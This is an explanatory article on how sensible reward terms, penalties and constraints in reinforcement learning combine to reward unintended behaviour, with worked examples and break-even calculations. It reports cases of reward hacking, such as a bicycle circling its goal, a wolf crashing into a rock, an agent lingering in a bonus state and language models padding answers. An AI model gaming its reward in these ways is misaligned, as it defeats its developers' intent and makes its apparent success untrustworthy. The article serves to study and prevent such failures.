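# Perverse Incentives from Interacting Objective Terms, and How to Search for Them

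## What it means for sensible objectives to interact

A perverse incentive is a feature of an objective that rewards unwanted behavior more than the intended behavior. In artificial intelligence, such incentives arise mainly in reinforcement learning, where a program attempts a task many times, receives a numerical reward for each attempt, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned the most. Developers seldom reward only one thing. They reward finishing the task, penalize wasted time, add a small reward for tidy formatting, and impose limits and written rules. Even when each of these is reasonable on its own, the combination can reward behavior that nobody wanted.

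### Training on a sum

An agent is a program that acts in steps. It may steer a simulated car, or it may be a language model (a program that generates text) that queries a search engine, reads the results and writes an answer. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions, and training changes it. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model as the policy, the prompt plus the text so far as its situation, and the next fragment of text as its action. The return is the total reward collected over one attempt. Luck affects each attempt, so the goal of training is a high expected return, which is the average over many attempts.

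In the usual training loop, the model makes several attempts at the same question, and a program or another model scores each one. The training algorithm then adjusts the model to make the higher-scoring attempts more probable, and moves on to the next question. The developers' intentions affect this loop only through the score.

When there are several things to reward, the score is normally a weighted sum:

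R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ

Each r is an objective term (a reward, bonus or penalty), and each w is its weight, the number that multiplies the term before the terms are added. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) uses this form to distinguish the weights a designer writes down from the weights that would express what the designer wants. In practice, the sum can be short. The image-searching agent in *Learning to Persist in Visual Search* (2026) trains on four terms: accuracy with a weight of 0.8, correct format with 0.2, economy with tools with 0.15, and a penalty for overlapping image crops with 0.2. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard method for training on human preferences, which has two terms, a learned estimate of how much people would like a response and a penalty for drifting from the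 original model.

A constraint is a limit the agent must respect. Developers enforce it with either a cutoff or a penalty whose weight adjusts during training. The survey by Yang and colleagues includes an example of each for response length. ThinkPrune gives zero reward to any response over a set length. LEASH raises its length penalty while responses exceed the target and lowers it when they are shorter.

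A rule is a requirement in words, such as "recommend emergency care when the symptoms call for it". Somebody must turn it into a number before it can enter the sum, commonly by having another model grade each response against a list of such requirements. This conversion loses information. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes a medical assistant that receives the same reward for a correct decision about urgency as for a reminder to stay hydrated. The reminder is easy to produce, while the decision takes clinical reasoning the model does not reliably have, so maximizing the sum does not favor the decision.

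### One bad term, or a bad combination

Sometimes a single term measures the wrong thing. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, trained a policy to control cars in a simulation where traffic merges onto a highway. The aim was short commutes, but one version of the reward measured average velocity. Small networks learned to merge, but larger ones learned to stop their car on the ramp so that the far more numerous cars on the highway never had to slow down. This raised the average velocity but made the average commute longer, because the passengers on the ramp never reached their destinations.

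Penalties can have the same defect. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) discusses penalizing a robot for having too much potential influence over its surroundings, as a way to prevent accidents. A naive version of this penalty could give the robot an incentive to destroy a vase, because doing so removes its option to break the vase later.

If a single term is bad, the fault remains even when an engineer deletes every other term. In a bad combination of two terms, each one improves behavior, or at least does no harm, when developers add it alone to the task reward. The fault appears only when both are present, so removing either one restores the intended behavior. Testing terms one at a time will therefore miss a bad combination, although it will catch a bad term.

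The usual terms do not distinguish between these two faults. Reward hacking, which means scoring well on the stated objective in a way its designers did not intend, covers both. Wang and colleagues call a reward misspecified when it fails to rank outcomes as the true objective would, a test that applies to the whole sum. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) divides reward hacking into flawed rewards and loosely built environments, but describes the boundary as fuzzy. The closest existing category is what Pan and colleagues call misweighting, where the reward includes the right considerations but gets their relative importance wrong. Bad combinations overlap with misweighting because reducing a weight will often repair them, but that weight may have seemed fine when tested on its own.

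### A worked example

Suppose an agent answers questions with the help of a search engine. It earns a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong answer or for abstaining. On one kind of question, it is right 55% of the time after four searches and 20% of the time if it guesses without searching. Its developers consider adding two penalties, 1 for each wrong answer and 0.05 for each search.

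Searching and then answering returns an average of 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.10 with the penalty alone, 0.55 − 4 × 0.05 = 0.35 with the cost alone, and 0.55 − 0.45 − 0.20 = −0.10 with both.

| Reward | Search four times, then answer | Guess at once | Abstain at once | Best-paid behavior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 0.55 | 0.20 | 0 | Search |
| With the penalty | 0.10 | −0.60 | 0 | Search |
| With the cost | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0 | Search |
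| With both | −0.10 | −0.60 | 0 | Abstain |

The agent abstains only in the last row, on questions it could have answered correctly more than half the time, and it does so without searching. If it had already run the four searches, answering would still score 0.10 more than abstaining, because the search penalty is the same either way.

The penalty lowers the return for searching by 0.45 and the cost lowers it by 0.20, and together they lower it by exactly 0.65. Their effects on behavior don't add up in the same way, because a policy that maximizes return picks the option with the highest return. Searching can remain the best option under either deduction alone, yet have a return below zero under both.

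Both additions address real problems. Without a penalty, any guess with some chance of being right scores better on average than abstaining. *EchoSpec* (Yang, Zeng and Li, 2026) measured the effect by training a search agent on a reward given only for matching the reference answer, then asking it questions whose supporting evidence had been deleted. The agent abstained on 47% of these questions before training, but on only 3% to 14%, depending on the run, within 100 training steps. Researchers also use the penalty in the table. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) trained models on exactly +1, 0 and −1. On one benchmark, an 8-billion-parameter model with access to retrieved documents answered 19.4% of questions wrongly, compared with 39.5% when trained on a reward that scored wrong answers and abstentions alike. Accuracy was also lower, at 56.6% instead of 60.3%, but many developers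 would accept that. *TIAR* (2026) shows that this reward favors answering whenever the chance of being right exceeds one half, so it favors answering at 55%.

The case for penalizing searches is similar, though the evidence is more mixed. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026) reports that rewarding correctness alone increased one model's tool use from 2.2 to 6.8 rounds per question. Tang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SAAS*, found that about half of their agent's searches came after it already had enough evidence. In *ToolSciVer* (2026), adding an efficiency term cut tool calls from 1.05 to 0.74 per example and raised accuracy by four to five percentage points on two benchmarks. But when Tang and colleagues applied a flat penalty to searches, accuracy fell below that of the agent trained without it, and training collapsed at around step 250. A search penalty can therefore do harm even when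 it is the only term added, so testing is needed to tell whether it is "sensible alone".

How terms interact depends as much on the agent's options as on the terms themselves. *Look Closer, Look Back, or Wait for Agentic Streaming Video Understanding* (2026) considers an agent that must answer, either directly or after using a tool. Using a tool yields less reward than answering directly when the accuracy it adds is smaller than its cost divided by one plus the wrong-answer penalty. Raising the penalty lowers this threshold, which makes tools more worthwhile. In the table, if abstention is excluded, searching beats guessing by 0.15 with the cost alone and by 0.50 with both additions. The penalty therefore offsets the cost when the agent has to answer, but compounds it when the agent may decline.

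### Measuring the interaction

An interaction effect is a change in behavior that appears when terms are combined and that none of them produces when added alone. To put a number on it, let U be the intended performance, measured separately from the reward, and compare four agents:

Interaction = U(both) − U(first) − U(second) + U(neither)

This difference of differences is the change from adding the second term when the first is present, minus the change from adding it when the first is absent. With U as the share of questions answered correctly, the example gives 0 − 0.55 − 0.55 + 0.55 = −0.55. Adding either term alone leaves the share at 0.55, but adding both reduces it to 0.

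The result depends heavily on U. If the developers care about right answers minus wrong ones, searching is worth 0.10 in the first three rows, abstaining is worth 0 in the last, and the interaction shrinks to −0.10. If they also regard each search as a real loss of 0.05, searching is worth −0.10 in every row and the interaction is +0.10. Abstaining is then the better behavior, so combining the terms has improved the agent. Most developers who set a search penalty of 0.05 probably mean it as a nudge against waste, and would not say that twenty searches cancel out a right answer. But because the same four agents can count as a failure or a success depending on U, someone has to choose U before looking at them.

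Positive interactions also occur on less contentious measures. *TIER* (2026) trained models to chain several tools together, using separate reward terms that included whether a call could be parsed and whether it ran. Adding either of these terms alone to a basic reward left success on six-step tasks at 0%, so a developer who tested the terms one at a time would have discarded them all. Using the full set raised success to 90%.

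The formula needs all four agents, but published reports of failures often don't include them all. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, trained a search agent on a sum of five terms: correctness, a bonus for answers grounded in the retrieved text, and penalties for tool calls, repeated queries and malformed calls. By about step 1,000, the training score had risen to around 0.50, while accuracy on held-out questions had fallen from 26.8% to 19.9%. Verma attributes this to the structure of the sum, because the four added terms counted whether or not the answer was right. That explanation is plausible, and the added terms did serve a purpose, since an agent rewarded for correctness alone collapsed into repeated tool calls. But the runs that removed single terms were unfinished or had not started, so one term, such as the grounding bonus, could still be mostly responsible.

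Comparing trained agents is also difficult because training does not always find the behavior with the highest reward. Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *KARL*, found that the +1, 0, −1 reward often led models to abstain on every question, even without a search penalty. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, gave a search agent a reward of 0.05 for abstaining and nothing for a wrong answer, and it abstained 99.9% of the time. Without the abstention reward, the same kind of agent got 49% of questions right, so trying to answer would have earned roughly ten times as much reward as abstaining. When an agent trained on the sum of two reward terms abstains, the cause may be the sum itself, as in the table, or the way the algorithm learns. Calculating the expected reward of each behavior helps distinguish the two.

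Social policy has a close parallel. A government designs housing benefit, food aid and childcare subsidies separately, and each program reduces support as earnings rise, at a rate that on its own still leaves work worthwhile. But a household receiving all three faces all three reductions at once. If the programs withdraw, say, 30, 25 and 35 cents for each extra dollar earned, the family keeps 10 cents before tax. Economists call the combined loss, including taxes, an effective marginal tax rate, and they calculate it by applying all the programs' rules to one household at a time.

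## How added rewards and penalties change the best behavior

In the question-answering example, combining two deductions changed which behavior scored highest, even though the deductions were only added together. A developer can use a little algebra to find the weights at which such a change happens.

### Straight lines and corners

A fixed policy collects, on average, a fixed amount of each objective term. The policy of searching four times and then answering collects 0.55 right answers, 0.45 wrong answers and 4 searches per question. If J(π) is the list of these averages for a policy π, and w is the list of weights, the policy's expected return is

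w · J(π) = w₁J₁(π) + w₂J₂(π) + … + wₙJₙ(π)

A fixed policy behaves the same way whatever the reward weights are, so its return is a linear function of each weight. Raising the penalty per search by 0.01 lowers the return of the four-search policy by 0.04 and doesn't change the return of a policy that never searches.

Training, if it works perfectly, finds the policy with the highest return at the chosen weights:

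V*(w) = max over π of w · J(π)

*A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) graphs this with one line for each policy. The best achievable return is the upper edge of these lines, made of straight pieces that meet at corners. The edge is also convex, meaning that a straight line between any two points on it never passes below it. This is because the policy that is best halfway between two settings of the weights has a return there equal to the average of its returns at the two settings. Neither of those returns can exceed the best achievable return at its setting, so the best return at the halfway point is at most the average of the best returns at the two settings. *The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves the same result for any mixture of two settings.

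Along each straight piece, the same policy is best, so behavior doesn't change. Where two pieces meet, two policies tie, and past that point the other one is best. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) describes the same structure by plotting what each policy collects. The achievable points form a solid with flat faces, and each corner corresponds to a deterministic policy, one that always acts the same way in the same situation. The weights set the direction in which training looks for the farthest point. That point stays at one corner through small changes in the weights, then moves to another as the changes get larger.

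The two policies earn the same return at the point where one overtakes the other, so the best achievable return doesn't jump when behavior does. With a penalty of 1, raising the search cost from 0.024 to 0.026 lowers the best return from 0.004 to 0, while the share of questions answered correctly falls from 55% to 0%. A developer who watched only the training reward would probably miss this change in behavior.

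Some behaviors are not the best at any weights. The 2014 survey gives the example of a mine owner who can send equipment to a site with one mineral, a site with another, or a third site with smaller amounts of both. The owner may prefer the third site, but if its yields are low enough, no weighting of the two minerals selects it. Moderate searching can have the same problem. Suppose that two searches raise accuracy only from 20% to 35%, because most questions also need a fact that takes further searching to find. Whatever the penalty per search, the returns for guessing and for searching four times then average more than the return for two searches, so at least one of them beats it. A developer therefore cannot make two searches the best behavior by adjusting the penalty.

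### Break-even weights

Let p be the penalty for a wrong answer and c the cost of each search. Searching four times returns 0.55 − 0.45p − 4c, guessing returns 0.20 − 0.80p, and abstaining returns 0. Searching and abstaining break even when

0.45p + 4c = 0.55

With a penalty of 1, the break-even search cost is 0.025, half of what the developers in the example chose. With their search cost of 0.05, the break-even penalty is about 0.78. Without the other term, either weight could go considerably higher:

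| Weight the developer raises | Other term | Searching stops being best at | Behavior that replaces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search cost | No penalty | 0.0875 | Guess |
| Search cost | Penalty of 1 | 0.025 | Abstain |
| Penalty | No search cost | 1.22 | Abstain |
| Penalty | Search cost of 0.05 | 0.78 | Abstain |

A developer who tests the terms separately would therefore approve any search cost below 0.0875 and any penalty below 1.22, but abstaining is best in about 32% of the combinations within those limits. The separate tests also don't show that the search cost can lead to abstaining, because raising it alone leads to guessing.

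Real training sets contain questions of varying difficulty, and each kind has its own break-even point. If q is the chance of being right after four searches, searching beats abstaining when

q > (p + 4c) / (1 + p)

With a penalty of 1, this threshold is 50% without a search cost and 60% with a search cost of 0.05, so the search cost makes the agent give up on questions it would get right between 50% and 60% of the time. If few questions fall in that range, the combination does little harm. Across a varied set of questions, the number of answers falls gradually as a weight is raised, even though the agent's behavior on each kind of question changes abruptly.

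### The wolf and the rock

An agent's best behavior can depend as much on its skill as on the reward weights. In 2021, a simulated wolf became popular on the Chinese web for killing itself instead of hunting sheep. The wolf earned 10 points for catching a sheep, lost 1 for running into a rock, and lost 0.1 for each second of delay, according to *The AI Wolf Refuses to Play the Game*, an issue of ChinAI, a newsletter that translates Chinese writing about AI. After 20,000 training iterations, the wolf had become worse at catching sheep and had learned to end its life by running into a rock.

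A wolf that crashes immediately loses 1 point, the same as it loses in ten seconds of chasing without catching a sheep. If a round lasts 20 seconds, a wolf that chases throughout scores 10n − 2 on average, where n is the average number of sheep it catches. Crashing immediately scores better whenever n is below 0.1.

The time penalty caused the wolf to crash. Without it, an unsuccessful chase would have carried no penalty, while a crash would still have carried a penalty of 1. The collision penalty discouraged crashing, but it was too small relative to the time penalty, so the wolf could lose less by crashing early than by continuing an unsuccessful chase. Removing the collision penalty would not have helped, because an immediate crash would then have carried no penalty, so the game isn't a bad combination in the strict sense.

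The scoring works for a skilled wolf. Catching one sheep after T seconds earns 10 − 0.1T, which beats crashing for any T under 110 seconds. One of the game's designers, known as Sdust, said the main problem was too little training, and with more iterations the wolf learned to catch sheep. Crashing scored best only for a wolf that could not yet hunt. Developers should therefore calculate break-even points for a beginner as well as for an expert. For example, a question-answering agent might reach 70% accuracy with practice, above the 60% threshold, but if it learns early to abstain, it stops getting that practice.

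### Bonuses the agent can collect repeatedly

An agent rewarded only for finishing a task may never finish it by chance, and so learn nothing. Developers therefore often add small rewards along the way, which is called reward shaping. This can go wrong when the agent can return to a place and collect the same bonus again. A bonus of 0.05 collected every ten steps adds up to 5 over an attempt of 1,000 steps, five times the reward of 1 for completing the task.

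*Specification Gaming Examples*, a public list of such failures, includes a simulated bicycle that Randløv and Alstrøm trained in 1998. They rewarded it for moving toward a goal but did not penalize it for moving away, so it learned to ride in circles around the goal, earning reward on the half of each lap that approached the goal and losing none on the other half. The list also includes a soccer robot that earned a reward for touching the ball and learned to vibrate against it, and a racing boat that circled through the same targets instead of finishing the race. Course slides from Brown University (2024) suggest carefully balancing the sizes of the rewards, but warn that this is difficult in practice.

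One added bonus is enough to cause each of these failures, but combinations of bonuses can also cause loops. Suppose each lap incurs 0.05 in time penalties and passes two places that each give a bonus of 0.03. Each lap loses 0.02 if only one bonus is added but gains 0.01 if both are, so the plan with the highest total reward is to keep circling and finish at the last moment, if at all.

### Rewarding the means as well as the end

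The agent does not need to loop if it can stay where the bonus is. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives an example with three states. The agent starts in a common state, which gives no reward and takes a long time to leave. It then reaches a preparatory state, which gives a reward of −1 per step and where it can stay indefinitely. From there it can move to the goal, where it receives a large reward once and then returns to the common state.

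Suppose the goal is worth 100 and leaving the common state takes 100 steps on average. A full cycle takes 102 steps and earns 99, or about 0.97 per step. Suppose a designer then regards the preparatory state as progress and gives it a reward of 5 instead of its true cost of 1. Completing the cycle now scores about 1.03 per step, but staying in the preparatory state scores 5 per step. By the true reward, staying there earns −1 per step, which is the worst any policy can do. Staying scores more than completing the cycle whenever the preparatory reward is above 0.99, which is less than 1% of the reward for the goal.

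Marklund and colleagues prove a general result for this three-state example. They define a state's value as the future reward it leads to, relative to the average, and suppose a designer mixes some of that value into the reward. For any share, however small, the best policy under the mixed reward is the worst under the true reward if the goal is rewarding enough and takes long enough to reach again. They expect similar problems wherever the agent cannot revisit rewarding states often but can easily stay in useful, unrewarding ones. They illustrate this with more realistic cases but leave a general proof to future work.

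The same mistake can happen without anyone adding a bonus. When developers learn a reward from people's choices between short clips of behavior, people may choose a clip because of what they expect to happen next, but standard methods assume that only the reward within the clip matters. Marklund and colleagues show that, with unlimited comparisons of single steps from the same starting state, such a method learns the value of each state instead of its reward. In the three-state example, the resulting agent stays in the preparatory state.

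### Bonuses that cancel out

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a form of shaping that avoids both problems, and traced some well-known shaping failures to bonuses that lacked it. The designer chooses a potential Φ(s), a number that estimates how promising each state s is. The agent then receives a reward for the change in potential when it moves from s to the next state s′:

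F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount factor, a number no greater than 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards. With γ = 1, moving from a potential of 2 to one of 5 earns 3, and moving back loses 3, so the bicycle would gain nothing by circling. In the three-state example, the agent would earn a bonus for entering the preparatory state, get nothing for staying there, and lose the same amount if it returned to where it started.

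The general proof adds up the bonuses over an attempt of T steps. As *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains, each step subtracts the potential that the previous step added. Everything in the middle cancels:

F₀ + γF₁ + … + γᵀ⁻¹Fₜ₋₁ (with t = T) = γᵀΦ(final state) − Φ(first state)

If the potential of every final state is zero, the added rewards total −Φ(first state), whatever the agent does in between. Every policy's return shifts by the same amount, so the best policy stays the best. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) notes that this holds even if the potential is a poor guide or changes during training. It also notes that attempts of finite length must end with a potential of zero. Otherwise, a wolf that earned points for getting close to a sheep could keep them by ending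 the attempt with a crash into a nearby rock.

Potential-based terms also can't change the best policy when combined. A weighted sum of potentials is another potential, so the total effect still cancels however many terms a developer adds and whatever their weights. The guarantee covers only which policy is best, and training may not find that policy. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) examines when such guarantees hold in modern training systems, which may rescale rewards or reuse old attempts.

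Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Apart from rescaling the whole reward, any change of another form can make a worse policy earn the most reward, unless the designer knows more about the environment. A bonus of another form may be harmless in a particular task, but its form alone does not guarantee that.

Most terms used in practice are not potential-based, often for the good reason that developers want them to change which behavior is best. For example, developers penalize searches because they want fewer of them. A potential-based search penalty would cancel out by the end of the attempt, leaving the best number of searches unchanged. The same applies to penalties for wrong answers and rewards for correct formatting.

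The potential-based form suits terms that exist only to speed up learning, such as a bonus for approaching a goal, but developers often use ordinary bonuses for this too. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* reports that robotics has relied mainly on ordinary shaping. In its tests on a humanoid robot, potential-based terms sped up learning only slightly, but they were much less sensitive than ordinary terms to the size of their weights, which is arguably more useful when several terms have to work together.

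### Paying for good behavior only when the answer is right

The search agent that Verma trained on five terms shows what can happen when the added terms are supposed to shape behavior. The reward was

R = F + B

where F measures how well the answer's words match the reference answer, from 0 to 1, and B is the weighted sum of the four behavior terms, the grounding bonus minus the three penalties. By step 1,000, when the training score had risen and held-out accuracy had fallen by about seven percentage points, the agent was making about one query per question, and its grounding score, which measures support from the retrieved text, was about 88%. It had become economical and well grounded, and more often wrong.

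The trade could easily have raised the agent's total reward. If F fell by as much as accuracy did, the agent lost only about 0.07 in reward, and any larger improvement in B would have made up for it. Verma overstates the case in arguing that changing the weights would only move the problem. With small enough weights on the behavior terms, no improvement in B could make up for a lower F, although those terms might then have little effect.

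Training collapsed around step 1,302, with responses growing too long. Verma doubled the maximum length, but the collapse recurred by step 1,416, which Verma took as evidence that the fault lay in the reward's structure. The remedy was a gate, a rule that pays one term only when another condition is met. Here the condition is correctness, and the gate opens gradually:

R = F + F · σ(F) · B, where σ(F) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶠ), with F as the exponent

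The multiplier F · σ(F) is 0 for a completely wrong answer, 0.31 when F is 0.5, and 0.73 for a perfect answer. A completely wrong answer earns nothing for good behavior. The benefit over an all-or-nothing gate is probably partial credit, which distinguishes an almost-right answer from a hopeless one. Verma prefers the multiplier partly because it keeps the reward differentiable, but the training algorithm uses only the score and doesn't need a differentiable reward.

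In the question-answering example with a penalty of 1, applying this gate to the search cost alone would raise the break-even search cost from 0.025 to about 0.062. Searching would then remain the best option at the developers' cost of 0.05. With an all-or-nothing gate, the break-even cost would be about 0.045, so abstaining would still be the best option by a small margin.

The gate cancels penalties as well as bonuses when the answer is wrong, so the agent loses no reward for pointless searches on questions it cannot answer. The penalties also need a limit, because a perfect answer would earn less than a completely wrong one if B fell below about −1.37.

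To test the design, Verma changed parts of it and retrained the agent. The agent trained on the ungated sum did not collapse, unlike the one rewarded for correctness alone, but it performed worse than the gated version. Among the runs that changed the reward's structure, the one with a constant-weight gate performed worst. These results favor the gate, but since an ungated run did not collapse, they also suggest that something besides the sum contributed to the original collapse. The runs that each removed one behavior term add little evidence because they did not finish. The longest, without the grounding bonus, ran out of memory at about step 618.

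These results all come from one author, mostly from single runs, and the measurements are uncertain. Verma initially chose between versions of the agent using about 36 questions per dataset, which gives a margin of error of roughly 16 percentage points. In two later evaluations with 500 questions per dataset, the best agent's average accuracy was 30.8% and 23.1%. Verma has not explained this difference, which is larger than the fall in accuracy that motivated the gate.

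Verma also warns that if a task is so hard that F is close to 0 on almost every attempt, the behavior terms almost never count. The agent then gets almost no reward for searching well, even though better searching might be what it needs. On MuSiQue, a benchmark whose questions require several linked facts, one version of Verma's agent scored 0.0%. For such tasks, Verma recommends first training the model on worked examples, giving partial credit, or starting with easier questions.

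## Thresholds, constraints and penalties for side effects

When the penalty for an action has a fixed weight, an agent will still take the action whenever it gains more than it loses, so the number of times it does so can vary. An agent that loses 0.05 for each search will still search when the extra accuracy is worth more than that, and a simulated car that loses 100 points for a collision will cause one if doing so gains it 101. Developers who want to control how often an action happens often set a limit instead, such as an average of at most two searches per question, and let the penalty per search vary to keep the agent within it.

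### Finding the price that enforces a limit

A constrained objective has a task reward and a cost with a ceiling:

maximize J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

Here J_R is the expected task reward of policy π, J_C is its expected cost and d is the ceiling. The cost can be anything the developers want to limit, such as searches, collisions or harmful responses. Most training algorithms need a single score, so developers turn the limit back into a price:

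L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d)

The multiplier λ is a weight that adjusts during training. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, calls it a learned price of constraint violation. The algorithm trains the agent for a while on the task reward minus λ times the cost, measures the average cost, and then updates the multiplier:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_C − d))

The step size η controls how fast the multiplier changes. The multiplier rises while the cost is above the ceiling and falls while the cost is below it, but never drops below zero.

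Suppose the question-answering agent from earlier has no penalty for wrong answers and a ceiling of two searches per question. Searching four times (55% accuracy) and guessing (20% accuracy) have the same expected reward when the penalty per search is 0.0875. Suppose also that η is 0.01 and that training finds the best policy in every round.

| Round | Multiplier | Best behavior | Searches per question | Change in multiplier |
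|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Search four times | 4 | +0.02 |
| 2 to 4 | 0.02 to 0.06 | Search four times | 4 | +0.02 each |
| 5 | 0.08 | Search four times | 4 | +0.02 |
| 6 | 0.10 | Guess | 0 | −0.02 |
| 7 | 0.08 | Search four times | 4 | +0.02 |

From round 5 on, the agent alternates between searching on every question and guessing on every question. Over time it averages exactly two searches and 37.5% accuracy, which is the best it can do within the limit. But a developer who stops training after any of these rounds and deploys the latest version gets a policy that is either over the limit or far below it.

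Holding the multiplier at 0.0875 doesn't solve this, because searching, guessing and every mixture of the two then earn the same. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) demonstrates the problem with two states and one limit. The best policy in that example chooses randomly between two actions in a specific proportion, and no fixed multiplier singles out that proportion. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) describes a patrolling agent that must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the rest as possible in the place between them. No fixed weights produce this behavior either. The paper's solution is to keep updating the multipliers after training and let the agent observe them, so that it keeps switching between regions.

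The problem is milder when questions vary in difficulty, because the average number of searches then falls gradually as the multiplier rises, and a steady multiplier can bring it close to the ceiling. Even so, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, found that multipliers oscillate and overshoot, which makes agents break the limit during training. They reduced this by making the multiplier also respond to the current violation and to how fast the constrained quantity is changing. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a related delay, in which a multiplier that starts at zero stays there until the agent exceeds the ceiling.

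### Why the agent settles at the ceiling

When an agent averages 1.5 searches under a ceiling of 2, its multiplier falls, which lowers the penalty for each search. If searching more would let the agent answer more questions correctly, the penalty keeps falling until it does search more. The average stays below the ceiling only when the agent has nothing to gain from more searches, so the ceiling in effect works as an allowance.

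Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, observed this in a small simulated grid where an agent had to reach a goal without stepping on lava or letting its battery run low. Each type of violation had a limit of 1%. Under their method, both violation rates rose toward 1% as the multipliers adjusted, and they describe the agent as using its available cost budget. This is correct behavior if a 1% rate is acceptable, but developers who wanted no violations and set the limit at 1% to leave some slack would get a rate close to 1%.

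A limit does have an advantage over a fixed search penalty when the objective has other terms, because its multiplier adapts to them. With a penalty of 1 for wrong answers, the multiplier settles near the lower break-even value of 0.025 instead of 0.0875. The agent searches on half the questions and abstains on the rest, answering 27.5% correctly. With the fixed search penalty of 0.05, it abstained on every question. In terms of the share of correct answers, the interaction between the wrong-answer penalty and the limit is −0.10, compared with −0.55 between the wrong-answer penalty and the fixed search penalty.

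Several recent methods apply limits to language models. In one experiment, Girgis and colleagues trained models on grade-school math with brevity as the reward and correctness as a constraint. Their largest model, with 7 billion parameters, solved 88.7% of problems using an average of 257 tokens (word fragments). When trained with GDPO, which combines the same goals without constraints, it solved 76.8% using an average of 127 tokens. The constraint doesn't explain the whole difference, because a constrained version that combined the scores in a different order solved only 73.1%.

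In *IR3*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) put a ceiling on reward hacking itself. They estimate how much of a model's reward comes from features linked to known hacks, such as padding an answer to make it longer, and typically set the ceiling at 10% to 20% of the original amount. They aptly compare the multiplier that enforces this ceiling to a thermostat, which holds a room at its setting. Because the multiplier only keeps hacking under the ceiling, some will probably remain if it still earns reward.

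*Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a model to be helpful within a limit on harm, and caps the multiplier on the harm penalty. At the cap, the limit becomes a fixed penalty again, and the model may get a higher total reward by exceeding the limit. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) leaves the model unchanged and uses a small set of examples to find a multiplier for choosing among its candidate responses. This solves the constrained problem when the system ranks complete responses, but only approximates the solution when it steers the text token by token.

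These limits generally apply to averages. An average harm score of 1 can mean a hundred responses that each score 1, or ninety-nine that score 0 and one that scores 100. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) states that its method enforces safety on average rather than for each response, because a limit on every possible response would make training brittle.

### When constraints leave little room

Guarantees for multiplier methods usually assume, as Calvo-Fullana and colleagues do, that some policy satisfies all the limits with room to spare. Suppose their patrolling agent had to spend at least 60% of its time in each of the two regions. It could meet either requirement alone but not both. However it divides its time, the two shortfalls add up to at least 20 percentage points, so the sum of the multipliers keeps rising with every update. The task reward keeps its original weight and soon has almost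 no influence by comparison.

When the limits conflict, the developer gets no explicit warning and sees only multipliers that keep climbing and behavior that may swing from one region to the other. Andrews, Carpentier and Sathya (2026), in *Infeasible optimization problems and the hierarchical augmented Lagrangian method in imitation learning*, argue that such conflicts are a real cause of unstable training in robotics. Their example is a car that must limit its total acceleration and keep pedestrians safe, where stopping in time can require braking harder than the acceleration limit allows. Their method restores stability by steering training toward the policy that comes closest to satisfying the constraints, but someone still has to decide whether that policy is acceptable when one of the constraints protects pedestrians.

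A very tight limit can disrupt training even when it is achievable. On Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks, earlier researchers used a cost ceiling of 25. When *Reinforcement Learning in a Safety-Embedded MDP with Trajectory Optimization* (2023) lowered it to 0, training with multipliers became unstable and the agents no longer earned a reasonable reward. The cost can never drop below a ceiling of 0, so the multiplier can rise but cannot fall.

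### Hard cutoffs

A developer can also enforce a limit by withholding reward from any attempt that breaks it. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) gives the strictest form, which it attributes to Sootla and colleagues. The agent keeps track of its remaining budget z, and its reward is

r if z ≥ 0, and −∞ if z < 0

More often, developers give zero reward to any output that violates the threshold, as ThinkPrune does for responses that are too long. All violations then score the same, so the reward doesn't favor a near miss over a larger violation.

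Adding a second term can make this worse. Suppose an agent writes tests for a program. It gets a reward of 1 if the tests cover at least 60% of the code and 0 otherwise, and it loses 0.005 for each percentage point of coverage because running tests costs money. The last column shows the reward it would get if each point of coverage earned 0.01 instead of there being a cutoff.

| Coverage | Reward with the cutoff | Reward with proportional pay |
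|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | −0.10 | 0.10 |
| 59% | −0.295 | 0.295 |
| 60% | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 95% | 0.525 | 0.475 |

Raising coverage from 59% to 60% adds 0.995 to the reward, and every further point subtracts 0.005, so a skilled agent stops at 60%. If it can't control coverage precisely, it aims a little higher to be safe. An unskilled agent whose attempts all fall between 20% and 50% never receives the large gain. It scores best by writing fewer tests, so training moves it away from the threshold. Benefit cliffs in social policy have a similar jump, but a household loses money by crossing the threshold.

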